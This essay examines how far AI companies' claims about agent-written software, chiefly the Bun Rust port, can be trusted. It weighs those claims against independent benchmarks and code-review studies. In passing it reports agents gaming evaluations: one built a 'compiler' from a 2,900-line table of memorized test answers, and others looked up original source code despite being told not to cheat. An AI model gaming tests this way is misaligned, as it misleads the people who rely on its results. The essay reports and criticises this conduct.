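### Thousands of "unsafe" blocks

Rust programmers mark code "unsafe" when it does something the compiler can't verify, such as using a memory address supplied by a C++ library, and they take responsibility for checking it themselves. In July, Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of the word, covering some 27,000 lines, or about 4% of the Rust code. Of the unsafe blocks, 78% were a single line that dealt with C or C++.

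Piirainen, a longtime Bun user, took the number in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* as a sign that the port hadn't delivered the memory safety meant to justify it. He wrote just before version 1.4 came out that the rewrite "feels more like an Anthropic ad".

About 96% of the new code has Rust's compile-time checks, which none of the old Zig code had, so the 4% that is unsafe doesn't show that the port failed. Sumner expects the unsafe share to fall as the team moves from a literal translation to more natural Rust. But the 4% figure understates the remaining danger, because a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code relies on. Many of the unsafe blocks are also on the boundary between Bun and its C++ libraries, including the JavaScript engine. Sumner blames many of the old bugs on the difficulty of sharing memory with that engine.

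The port also didn't change Bun's C and C++ libraries. In October 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Google's C code for decompressing Brotli, a common compression format. An attacker could use it to overwrite memory and perhaps run code. The flaw affected Bun up to version 1.4.3, according to The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python and Other* (2026), and the team fixed it in 1.4.4. Node.js, Bun's main rival, had the same flaw, so the port didn't cause it, but it didn't protect Bun from it either.

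### What use has shown

Claude Code has run on the port since version 2.1.181, which Anthropic released on June 17. Willison (2026) checked this by searching the copy on his computer and found the version number of the unreleased Bun 1.4.0 and the names of 563 Rust files. This confirms that Anthropic shipped the port to its customers two months before the stable release.

Other companies have adopted the port too. Prisma, which makes database tools, launched a test version of a new service on it, and one of its engineers told Sumner that the port had solved problems with memory leaks and lost connections. Sumner chose that quotation for his own post. Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies, is a better example. In *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, Allam (2026) announced in October that Trigger.dev's new Bun option had dropped Node.js entirely and ran both the customers'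 code and the company's own on Bun 1.4.4. Allam repeats Bun's speed figures, but his company also measured memory use itself and would have to deal with any crashes.

Bun needed a lot of repair work in the first weeks after the merge. *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026), another automatic summary of Bun's changes, records fixes for 36 reachable security issues two days after the merge. *Security hardening and crash fixes land* (2026) reports that a week after the merge, the team also fixed a rare crash that could occur when Bun processed many files at once. Neither summary makes clear how many of these problems came from the port. Some were probably already in the Zig version, since a faithful translation copies old bugs.

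Rust can make a copied bug less harmful. In one case, the agents reproduced an old mistake in which Bun tried to write just past the end of a list. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version would have overwritten whatever came next in memory, but the Rust version stopped with an error. Sumner acknowledges that Zig could have done the same with a safety setting that Bun used only on Windows.

Fixes have continued since the stable release. Bun reported 202 fixed issues in version 1.4.1, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported 166 in October, compared with 92 in the last Zig release. These totals can't show whether Bun has become more or less reliable, because they include bugs of every age and agents now find and fix many that people might have left alone.

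エンジニアノート's *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's log from November, describes four things that stopped working when the developer upgraded two projects, including an old way of sending web headers and a settings file that Bun now reads more strictly. All four had simple fixes, and neither project's logic had to change. At least one user preferred to stay with Zig and developed *Cruller* (2026), a cut-down version of the old Bun that runs on a newer release of Zig.

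Maintenance is harder to judge. Sumner announced in June that Bun 1.4 would come out on July 7, but it arrived more than six weeks late, after a series of missed dates that Piirainen collected. By then Bun had more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes waiting for a decision), while React, a much more widely used project, had 441. Over the previous month, an automated account called robobun had made 15,800 commits and Sumner had made 790.

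Sumner's cost figures don't cover work after the merge. The port's commits cost about $25 each at list price. If robobun's commits cost the same, that month's total would have been about $400,000, more than twice the cost of the port. This is a rough guess, because a commit can be one line or a thousand, and many of robobun's went into new features. But a company that has to pay for its own tokens would want to know the real figure before copying Bun's approach.

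The team has used agents for at least one more port, a tool in Bun 1.4.3 that checks TypeScript code for errors and is based on Microsoft's Go version. Sumner reports that it passes all of TypeScript's official conformance tests and runs at least three times as fast as the original. The tests are public, so others can check whether it passes. A second large port also makes it less likely that the first was a fluke.

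### What still rests on Anthropic's word

The public code and its history support the claims about the port's size and speed, and outside users have confirmed that it works in real products. The cost is less certain because only Anthropic can see how many tokens the agents used. Given that number, anyone with a price list can check the calculation.

Sumner's remark that "barely anyone noticed" when Claude Code switched to the port is also hard to test. Claude Code has millions of users, so a serious fault would probably have caused a public outcry, which makes the claim believable. But users whose sessions crash can't easily tell whether Bun was the cause, and only Anthropic has the crash reports. Anthropic reported that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after the switch, and later that Bun 1.4 had cut its processor use by about half. jarred and colleagues attribute the second improvement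 to changes in memory management and in the JavaScript engine, so it isn't evidence for Rust.

The least supported claim is that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner gives no calculation. He wrote the first version of Bun, so he is well placed to guess, but he also works for the company that benefits from a high estimate. Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known programmer whom Gergely quotes, agrees that no engineer could have done the work in 11 days for $165,000, which supports the general idea but not Sumner's specific estimate.

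The estimate isn't obviously too high. Each of the three engineers would have had to translate and debug more than 700 lines every working day for a year, and Gergely notes that rewrites by hand often take twice as long as planned. The comparison with 11 days is more misleading, because a year's work by three engineers would presumably have produced something fit to release, while the agents' 11 days produced code that Sumner, by his own account, was not yet confident enough to release. The port was about 33 times as fast as his hypothetical team if measured to the merge, but only a little over three times as fast if measured to the stable release in August, though Bun's developers also added many features in those months.

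Sumner says he would never have approved a rewrite by hand, and that the realistic alternative was to keep Bun in Zig and continue fixing its bugs one at a time. So the port also did not save Anthropic three years of salaries.

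## The company as an unreliable narrator

Nobody can check Sumner's guess that three engineers would have needed a year to port Bun by hand, so readers have to decide how much to trust him. Literary critics have discussed a similar problem since 1961, when Wayne Booth introduced the idea of the unreliable narrator. Economists have since worked out how much to trust an interested party's claims, both when others can check them and when they can't.

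### From novels to company blogs

In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961; 2nd ed. 1983), Booth calls a narrator reliable if he speaks or acts in accordance with the norms of the work, and unreliable if he doesn't. These norms are the values and beliefs of the "implied author", roughly the author as a reader would imagine him from the book. Huckleberry Finn claims to be naturally wicked, while Mark Twain lets the reader see that Huck is good. Huck is sincere, and Booth notes that unreliable narrators are more often mistaken than lying.

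Later critics distinguished kinds of unreliability. Dan Shen's encyclopedia entry *Unreliability* describes a scheme by James Phelan, in which a narrator reports, interprets and judges events, and can do each wrongly or insufficiently. Narrators very often report events correctly but misinterpret them. Some agent demonstrations have the same fault. Cursor correctly reported that its agents had written more than a million lines of code, but that number was a poor measure of the browser's quality.

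Shen adds that reliability is a property of the narration, whatever the narrator's character, and can change as the story goes on. Lin first announced the browser without a version that people could run, but six months later he published scores for both failed and successful runs. It is therefore more useful to ask whether each account is reliable than whether Cursor is trustworthy.

A novelist who uses an unreliable narrator usually leaves clues so that readers can work out what really happened, but nobody does this in a company's blog post. Readers have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as in the code or in other people's accounts. Similarly, Booth points out that readers of the Book of Job accept that Job was "perfect and upright" because the author says so, but would never trust a real person's description of a friend so completely.

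Critics of AI companies tend to use blunter language than Booth's. *From the AI company storybook*, an essay on a personal website, comes close to his idea. It argues that all companies tell stories about themselves, and that AI companies are good at it and like to be seen as research labs. In a July 2026 thread started by codeinabox, programmers discussed Ray Myers's blog post about the Bun dispute, *Zig Creator Calls Spade a Spade, Anthropic Blows Smoke*. One of them wrote that Bun was not a reliable company and that people should be skeptical of its claims, but added that this didn't mean the port was badly written.

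### Lies, omissions, errors and limited views

Lies are hard to prove because the accuser has to show that the speaker believed the statement was false. Prosecutors accused the founder of Nate of lying when he told investors that software placed orders that people were placing by hand. Nobody has shown that Anthropic or Cursor lied about the compiler, the browser or Bun.

Selective disclosure means publishing true results while leaving out others that would change the picture. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. But Gemini had reasoned through each question up to 32 times, while GPT-4 had answered once after seeing five examples. Gemini scored only 83.7% under GPT-4's conditions, which was lower than GPT-4's score. It still won when both models were tested under Gemini's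 conditions, but GPT-4's score rose to 87.3%, so the lead was smaller than advertised. Google put all four numbers in its technical report, where few customers would look. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, an Asterisk article from that period, lists Gemini Ultra among the launches that readers should have treated with more scepticism.

A company can also leave out its reasoning. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded that their models were safe without explaining how their test results supported this, even though the models often did well on tests of dangerous abilities.

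Someone can be sincere, and right about everything they have seen, and still mislead others because they haven't seen enough. A company knows a great deal about how its agents performed on its own project and much less about how their code will run on other people's computers. Shen cites another critic, Greta Olson, who distinguishes narrators who are fallible because of their circumstances from those who are untrustworthy by disposition. Readers tend to forgive the first and suspect the second. That makes sense when judging people, but a customer who buys a tool because of a company's honest mistake loses as much money as one who was deceived.

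### What an interested party's word is worth

Suppose a company knows what share of a customer's tasks its agents can finish without help. The customer doesn't know, and thinks any share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The company would like the customer to buy as if the share were 10 percentage points higher than it is, but no higher, because badly disappointed customers leave. It can claim any share for free, and nobody can check the claim.

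*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that exact honest claims can't last under these conditions. If customers believed every figure, a company at 50% would claim 60%. Customers would learn to subtract 10 points, the company would then claim 70%, and so on. Only vaguer claims can stay credible. With a 10-point bias, the company can credibly convey only whether its agents are "weak" (below 30%) or "strong" (above 30%). A customer who hears "weak" should assume 15%, the middle of that range, and one who hears "strong" should assume 65%.

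The company has no reason to lie about whether its agent is weak or strong. The customer assumes the agent finishes 15% of tasks if the company says "weak" and 65% if it says "strong". If the agent finishes 29%, the company wants the customer to assume 39%, which is closer to 15%, so it says "weak". If the agent finishes 31%, the company wants the customer to assume 41%, which is closer to 65%, so it says "strong". But the customer can't tell an agent that finishes 35% of tasks from one that finishes 95%. If the company wants the customer to overestimate the agent by 25 points or more, or wants to look as capable as possible whatever the truth is, the customer learns nothing.

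This model leaves out some restraints on real companies, such as lawsuits and repeat customers. Still, it suggests that readers should treat a precise claim as a vague one when nobody can check it. Sumner's estimate of "about a year" is decent evidence that a rewrite by hand would have taken far longer than 11 days, but poor evidence that it would have taken 12 months rather than seven.

### When silence counts against a company

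Verifiable claims work differently from unverifiable ones. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) both consider sellers who can hide a fact but can't falsify it. Suppose five companies have agents that succeed 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, and each company can prove its rate at no cost. If they all keep quiet, customers assume the average, 50%. The two best companies gain by publishing, so they do. Customers now assume that a silent company is at 30%, the average of the remaining three, so the company at 50% publishes too. That lowers the average of the last two to 20%, so the company at 30% publishes. Only the worst company stays silent, and customers can infer that its rate is 10%.

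By this argument, readers should assume the worst about a company that withholds a fact it could easily prove. Cursor knew whether its browser compiled and, if it did, could have proved it by marking one working version. Cursor marked none, and the public code turned out to be broken.

The argument fails if the company might not know the fact. Anthropic can't publish a success rate for compilers if it has built only one. The argument also fails if the company has another reason to withhold the fact. Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's assessment because publishing it could speed up other developers. A company with excellent results would have that reason too, so the removal doesn't show that the evidence was unflattering.

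Readers also have to notice that something is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher. Players with low numbers often said nothing, and the guessers didn't lower their guesses enough in response. A company with something to hide can therefore gain by leaving it out, even if careful readers would draw the right conclusion.

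The number of failed attempts is especially hard to disclose convincingly. A company can prove that a run took place by publishing its logs, but it can't easily prove that there were no other runs. An honest company that succeeded on its first attempt looks the same to outsiders as one that failed 19 times before succeeding and deleted the failed runs.

### One success out of how many

Those hidden attempts change what a reader can infer from a success. Suppose a reader wants to know whether agents succeed at ambitious projects 10% or 60% of the time. A company attempts *k* projects, each with probability *p* of success, and publishes if at least one works. The chance that at least one works is called pass@k.

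| Projects tried | Chance of a publishable success if *p* = 0.1 | Chance if *p* = 0.6 | How far publication favours 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 6 to 1 |
| 5 | 41% | 99% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 88% | nearly 100% | 1.1 to 1 |

A reader who first thinks the two rates are equally likely should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 86% if the company announces a single attempt in advance and it succeeds. If the company secretly tried 20 projects and then reported a success, the probability should rise only to 53%, even though the published code could be identical in both cases.

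Publishing every result would be far more convincing than either. If the company reported all 20 attempts and 12 had worked, the results would favour the 60% rate by more than three million to one. A company with reliable agents therefore has a lot to gain from publishing its failure count, provided readers believe it.

This problem can arise even if no single company hides anything. If 20 companies each try one project and only the successful ones write about it, readers see only successes. Companies also choose projects that they expect to work, so even an honest success rate for compilers and browsers would overstate the rate for programming in general.

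Even one success shows that the true success rate isn't zero, however many failures came before it. Before 2026, many programmers would have doubted that agents could build a C compiler that compiles Linux, and one such compiler is enough to answer that doubt. Carlini and Lin also made their accounts less selective by describing some of their failures, including older models that couldn't do the job and designs that didn't work.

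### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge an AI's effect on their own work. Between February and June 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), as METR (2026) recalled in a February update.

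These programmers had nothing to sell and were experts judging their own work immediately after doing it, yet most of them got the direction of the effect wrong. Sumner's estimate is harder to make, because he has to imagine a year's work that nobody did. The trial shows that sincerity and expertise aren't enough to make such an estimate accurate. It doesn't show that his number is too high, because Bun's agents were much stronger than the tools of early 2025, and a port that takes 11 days leaves more room for error than a task that takes two hours.

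METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new group 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group, so both included no effect.

METR doesn't trust these results, because programmers had become so fond of AI that they avoided working without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones that AI helped most, so the estimates are probably too low. METR is careful and has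 nothing to sell, but it still produced a misleading number, this time one that made AI look worse than it was. It disclosed the problem when it published the number.

In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) looked at one cause of exaggeration. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on extra tasks once those tasks become easy. A researcher who builds a dashboard in one day instead of ten can truthfully report a tenfold speed-up, even if nobody needed the dashboard. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

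In METR's survey, seven people gave answers of at least tenfold to two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The survey is limited because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

AI companies use staff surveys to judge their own progress. According to METR, Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for its safety reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and polled 130 on Slack for its report on Mythos. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff were thinking of all the tasks they now do with AI, including those they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. If so, Anthropic may have misled itself about its progress before it reported the results to anyone else.

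### What happened with drug trials

Medicine has decades of evidence about what happens when companies test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical-evidence non-profit Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were about 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the industry-funded ones would. A positive result from a company is therefore still evidence, but weaker evidence than one from an independent group.

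The industry-funded studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality. They were somewhat better at blinding, or keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The difference must come from something those measures miss. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival or a poorly chosen dose, measure outcomes that are likely to improve, or test only drugs it already has good reason to think will work. AI companies make similar choices. Anthropic had its agents write a kind of program with excellent tests, and Sumner compared an 11-day port with a hypothetical year of work.

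Drug companies also chose which trials to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) could measure this because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the results of all 74 trials in the study. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Doctors who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but by the FDA's assessment only 51% had.

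No public agency keeps a record of AI companies' failed projects comparable to the registration of medical trials. Medical journals and the US government now require researchers to register many trials before they start, which makes it harder to hide a failure or change the goal afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large, government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard for them, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Registration may not fully explain the drop, because ordinary treatment had also improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help. The researchers were mostly academics working with public money, so companies aren't the only ones that need such rules.

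The result of an AI demonstration can be easier to check than the result of a drug trial. A patient who gets better after taking a pill might have recovered anyway, so doctors need a comparison group to know whether the pill worked, but nobody needs one to see whether a compiler can compile Linux. The drug evidence therefore gives little reason to doubt that a published program exists and runs, but more reason to doubt claims about how often agents succeed, how much they save, or how they compare with people.

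### Interested critics and modest companies

A company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies had to gain from warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. A motive matters only because the company might have made the same claim even if it were false, which is unlikely when any programmer can test the claim in an afternoon. Trigger.dev now relies on the Bun port, so readers who dismissed the port as advertising would have been wrong.

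Critics have interests too. VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, quoted Uljan Sharka, the head of the European AI company Domyn, as saying, "This is a big lie that is driving an unreasonable conversation." Sharka competes with both companies and would gain if customers and governments stopped believing them. Kelley, as the creator of Zig, had a stake in the argument over Bun. Even critics with no product to sell may want readers. In codeinabox's thread, one programmer dismissed Myers's post as aimed at AI sceptics who don't write code, and called them "a growing market". The remark was unkind and didn't answer Myers's arguments, but sceptical writers do have an audience to please.

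It would be inconsistent to discount Anthropic's account of Bun because the company has an interest in it and then accept Kelley's in full. What people say against their own interest deserves extra weight. Kelley disliked almost everything about the port, so his concession that it had succeeded is better evidence than any praise from Anthropic. Carlini's list of the compiler's faults also went against his own interest, so it deserves extra weight too.

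Companies sometimes understate what AI can do. Stein-Perlman argued that companies underestimated their models' dangerous abilities because they didn't try hard enough to bring them out, and published too little for outsiders to tell how much they had missed. METR found that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much the company's research had sped up. A reader who assumes every company claim is exaggerated will therefore sometimes make the error worse, particularly when the claim is that a model can't do something.

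## What independent tests of the same abilities find

Company claims can overstate or understate what agents can do, so it helps to compare them with tests by people who don't sell agents. Several groups now give agents work much like the compiler or the Bun port and count the failures. They have confirmed that agents can write large programs when they have good tests to work against, but have found much less evidence that the code is ready to use.

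### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR built the MirrorCode benchmark to find the largest program an agent can write by itself, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced it in June. The agent gets a working program, its documentation and some example tests, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. It can run the original any number of times to check the correct output, but it can't read the source code or go online. The 25 programs include compression tools, cryptography, interpreters (programs that run code in other languages) and software for biologists.

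The agent can check its work against the visible tests at any time, but on average 34% of the tests are held out. To solve a task, the new program must print exactly the same text as the original in every test, visible or held out. Without held-out tests, an agent could store the right answers and look them up. One agent did this on a different benchmark, where its "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Epoch AI also scores the finished code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the code can't secretly rely on it. As a further check, Epoch AI told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

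At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. Epoch AI thinks the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

The best-known result is for gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, though nobody timed one doing it. Assuming a 40-hour week, that would make the agent between 6 and 49 times as fast. This range is more informative than Sumner's single figure of a year for Bun because it shows readers how uncertain the estimate is.

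The cost was less than two cents per line of the original, about a twentieth of the Bun port's cost per line. The two jobs are hardly comparable, since Bun is over 30 times as large and Sumner paid for at least two reviewing agents on every change. The best copy of gotree also failed one of its 2,001 tests, an unusual case in a command for editing dates, so by MirrorCode's own rule the agent didn't solve the task. Epoch AI says so in a footnote but writes in the main text that Opus 4.7 "solved it". The slip is small, but it shows that independent testers can also slightly overstate their results.

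The Decoder's headline was about an agent that worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. No model solved any of the large tasks, so that run didn't produce a complete copy. An agent can work for a long time without completing its task, so the length of OpenAI's 25-hour run and Cursor's week-long run doesn't show that they succeeded either.

The source code of MirrorCode's programs was probably in the models' training data, just as GCC's was in Claude's before Claude wrote a C compiler. Epoch AI therefore screened the programs for signs that models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. If the agents had mainly been reproducing memorized code, the results should have been the reverse. Epoch AI still can't rule out that memorization helps, and a model may learn a lot from code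 it can't reproduce. Three of the 25 programs remain private, which should make it harder for developers to train on those tasks.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses a harder version of the test, which leaves out the small programs and has agents write each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and Ada. Ada has much less public code for a model to learn from. Each model gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, nearly five times as many tokens as Carlini's 16 agents used for the whole compiler. The score is the average share of attempts that pass every test. No model has solved the whole set. Leaderboard scores can't be compared directly with the 56% Opus 4.7 scored at launch, because the tasks and budgets are different.

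### ProgramBench

A month before MirrorCode came out, researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard reported what looked like the opposite result. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets the same kind of task for 200 open-source programs, ranging from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code. Agents running on nine models tried them, and none produced a program that passed every test. The best model, again Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six programs.

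Yang and colleagues also found that the agents tended to put everything in one file and write longer functions than people do, which makes code harder to maintain. In a separate experiment, they gave agents internet access and told them not to cheat. AI judges concluded that three of the four models tested had cheated on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly by looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on about half the tasks, so these rates are rough, but they suggest that a company reporting a similar project should say whether its agents were online, as Carlini did.

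| | MirrorCode (at launch) | ProgramBench (at release) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent could run while working | About two-thirds | None |
| Limit on each attempt | 1 billion tokens, or more for large programs | 1,000 steps and six hours |
| Needed to solve a task | Every test passed | Every test passed |
| Best model's score | 56% | 0% |

The two benchmarks have the same rule for success, but it is much harder to meet in ProgramBench, where the agent can't see any tests. The median program in ProgramBench has 770 tests. If they were independent, an agent that got each tested detail right 99.5% of the time would pass all of them only about 2% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 46%. Real tests overlap, so the true chances are higher, but a small error rate still makes passing every test much less likely. In MirrorCode, an agent can find most of its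 remaining mistakes by running the visible tests. Even so, an engineer who attempted some of MirrorCode's tasks by hand didn't recall ever getting a perfect score.

Despite the difference in budget, the typical agent wasn't running out of steps. On average, Opus 4.7 stopped after 93 calls to the model and $3.81, and GPT-5.4 after 16 calls and 33 cents. With no test results to contradict it, the typical agent apparently decided that it had finished, as Cursor's single agent had with the browser. Yang and colleagues chose a very simple harness so that differences in scores would come from the models. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it is a poor test of the most that agents can do.

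Cursor's later experiment supports this explanation. SQLite is one of the programs no agent fully rebuilt in ProgramBench, but Cursor's agents, with far larger budgets, eventually passed every test in their version. However, Cursor sells the harness and used different tests.

Some of ProgramBench's tasks may also be unfair, as one of MirrorCode's developers suspected. Yang and colleagues say they checked all 200 tasks and found no tests of undocumented commands. A critic then found two such commands in the tests for seqtk, a genetic sequence tool. Another reader found that the materials for FFmpeg, the video software, contained little more than a note saying the documentation was online, where the agent can't access it. When agents fail tasks like these, their scores partly reflect the benchmark's mistakes.

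In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks 2*, ProgramBench's lead researcher, John Yang, recalled that people had also called his earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, impossible. By August 2025 the best models were scoring 70% to 75% on SWE-bench Verified. The models' score of zero on ProgramBench lasted less than a week. By May 12, Lieret (2026) had announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at each of two settings, once in C and once in Python. He added that it did significantly better than Opus 4.7 on every ProgramBench measure. Opus came out ahead on MirrorCode, however, so a company could truthfully advertise either ranking.

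### Code that passes but can't be merged

The people who maintain a program need new code to be easy to read, extend and fix, as well as correct. In August 2025 METR gave an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, of which four had passed, and judged that none could go into the project as it was. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting. Submissions that had passed would have needed about 26 minutes of further work, roughly a third of the time that a person had taken to do the whole task. An agent that does two-thirds of the work is useful, but a customer who relied on the 38% pass rate would have overestimated how many tasks it could finish alone.

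The reviewers in that study hadn't written the projects, and they knew that an agent had written the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) fixed both problems. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by agents without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such judgements vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

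METR notes that the agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer whose change is rejected can read the comments and try again. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and better instructions might remove many of the style problems. But the SWE-bench Verified score a company advertises is still roughly twice the share of its agent's work that a maintainer would have accepted straight away.

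More recent models still show a gap, and its size varies widely. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports how often each model's code works, and how often it both works and satisfies a judge of its design. GPT-5.5 led on the first measure with 56.8% but fell to 15.9% on the second, while Fable 5 fell from 46.5% to 29.1%. METR had also found GPT-5 weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. Design is partly a matter of taste, and Snorkel AI, which runs the benchmark, sells data to AI developers, so other groups should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

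Tests can also be too strict, and a broken task can fail a correct answer and make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 coding tasks as potentially broken, and agents and engineers then examined them more closely. METR checked its own sample for good code that the tests had rejected and found it on only one of 27 issues.

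Studies of code that people actually accepted give a more favourable picture of agents, but acceptance is also a weak standard. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers about 212,000 proposed changes to files that set up servers and networks. Within the same project, maintainers accepted changes labelled as an agent's work 8.4 percentage points less often than human changes, and unlabelled agent changes 2.1 points less often. Maintainers may be prejudiced against the label, or people may take more care over agents' work when they submit it as their own. Both gaps are far smaller than the one in METR's experiment, probably in part because people chose which changes to submit and could correct them first.

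*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured the effect of 30 agent-written changes that were meant to make programs faster. Maintainers had merged all of them, but nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Where a change came with its own tests, the tests usually passed on the old code too, so they couldn't have shown any improvement. A count of merged changes, such as the commits by Bun's automated account, is therefore a poor measure of progress.

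### The CRUX experiments

Unlike benchmarks, the open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues run in their CRUX project let the agent interact with the outside world. In the first, the iPhone app experiment described earlier, the agent succeeded in getting an app into Apple's App Store. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest was presumably spent waiting for Apple's approval, the only remaining step.

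Both figures are accurate, but either could mislead. If a company advertised its agent with the $25 figure, a customer who copied the project might get a bill 40 times as large. A critic could cite the $1,000 as evidence that agents are an expensive way to make a simple app, even though the programming cost almost nothing. An agent with a sensible way of waiting would have cost much less, so the result partly reflects the harness.

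The agents did worse in the second experiment, on open-ended AI research, which Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026. A bad set-up is unlikely to explain the failures, because a replication with a different model and harness had similar results. By contrast, OpenAI estimates that its agents complete nearly half of the shorter research tasks unaided. The results may differ because OpenAI's researchers give their agents a defined piece of a project, while in open-ended research the agent also has to decide what is worth trying and whether a result means anything. Anthropic's estimate that Claude did none of the company's research fully autonomously in August is consistent with this explanation.

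### How the showcases compare

MirrorCode is better evidence than the C compiler of whether agents can build a substantial program without human help. Carlini redesigned the tests while his agents worked, whereas nobody intervened during MirrorCode's runs. Epoch AI also reports how often the agents failed. The gotree result is worth taking seriously even for someone who dismissed the compiler as a stunt.

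The findings are different for the largest programs. MirrorCode gives no credit for partial success, but agents that failed typically still passed 90% or more of the tests, and a program like that can look very good in a video. Claude's compiler, which passes 99% of most test suites, would count as a failure under MirrorCode's rule, as would Cursor's browser, which only "kind of works". The companies were often reporting partial successes, so their agents haven't necessarily done anything that the independent testers' agents couldn't.

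Bun is the exception, because Sumner's agents passed the whole test suite on a program far larger than gotree. They had an easier starting point because they could read the old source code, while the agents in MirrorCode and ProgramBench could only watch the old program run. They also had Sumner's help. Neither benchmark tests ports of that kind, so the best outside evidence for Bun is still that other companies use it.

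The results give the least support to claims about replacing engineers. The mergeability studies found that working code often needs more work from a person before it can be merged, which the demonstrations hardly measured. Lattner's review of the compiler is the closest thing to a maintainer's assessment of a demonstration, and he too found code designed to pass the tests.

### Who pays the testers

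Few of these testers are entirely disinterested. Many of the researchers behind ProgramBench work for Meta, which trains its own models, and all nine models in the study came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta has something to gain from showing that its rivals' agents score zero. However, the researchers published the benchmark, so anyone who suspects bias can rerun it, and Lieret quickly announced OpenAI's success.

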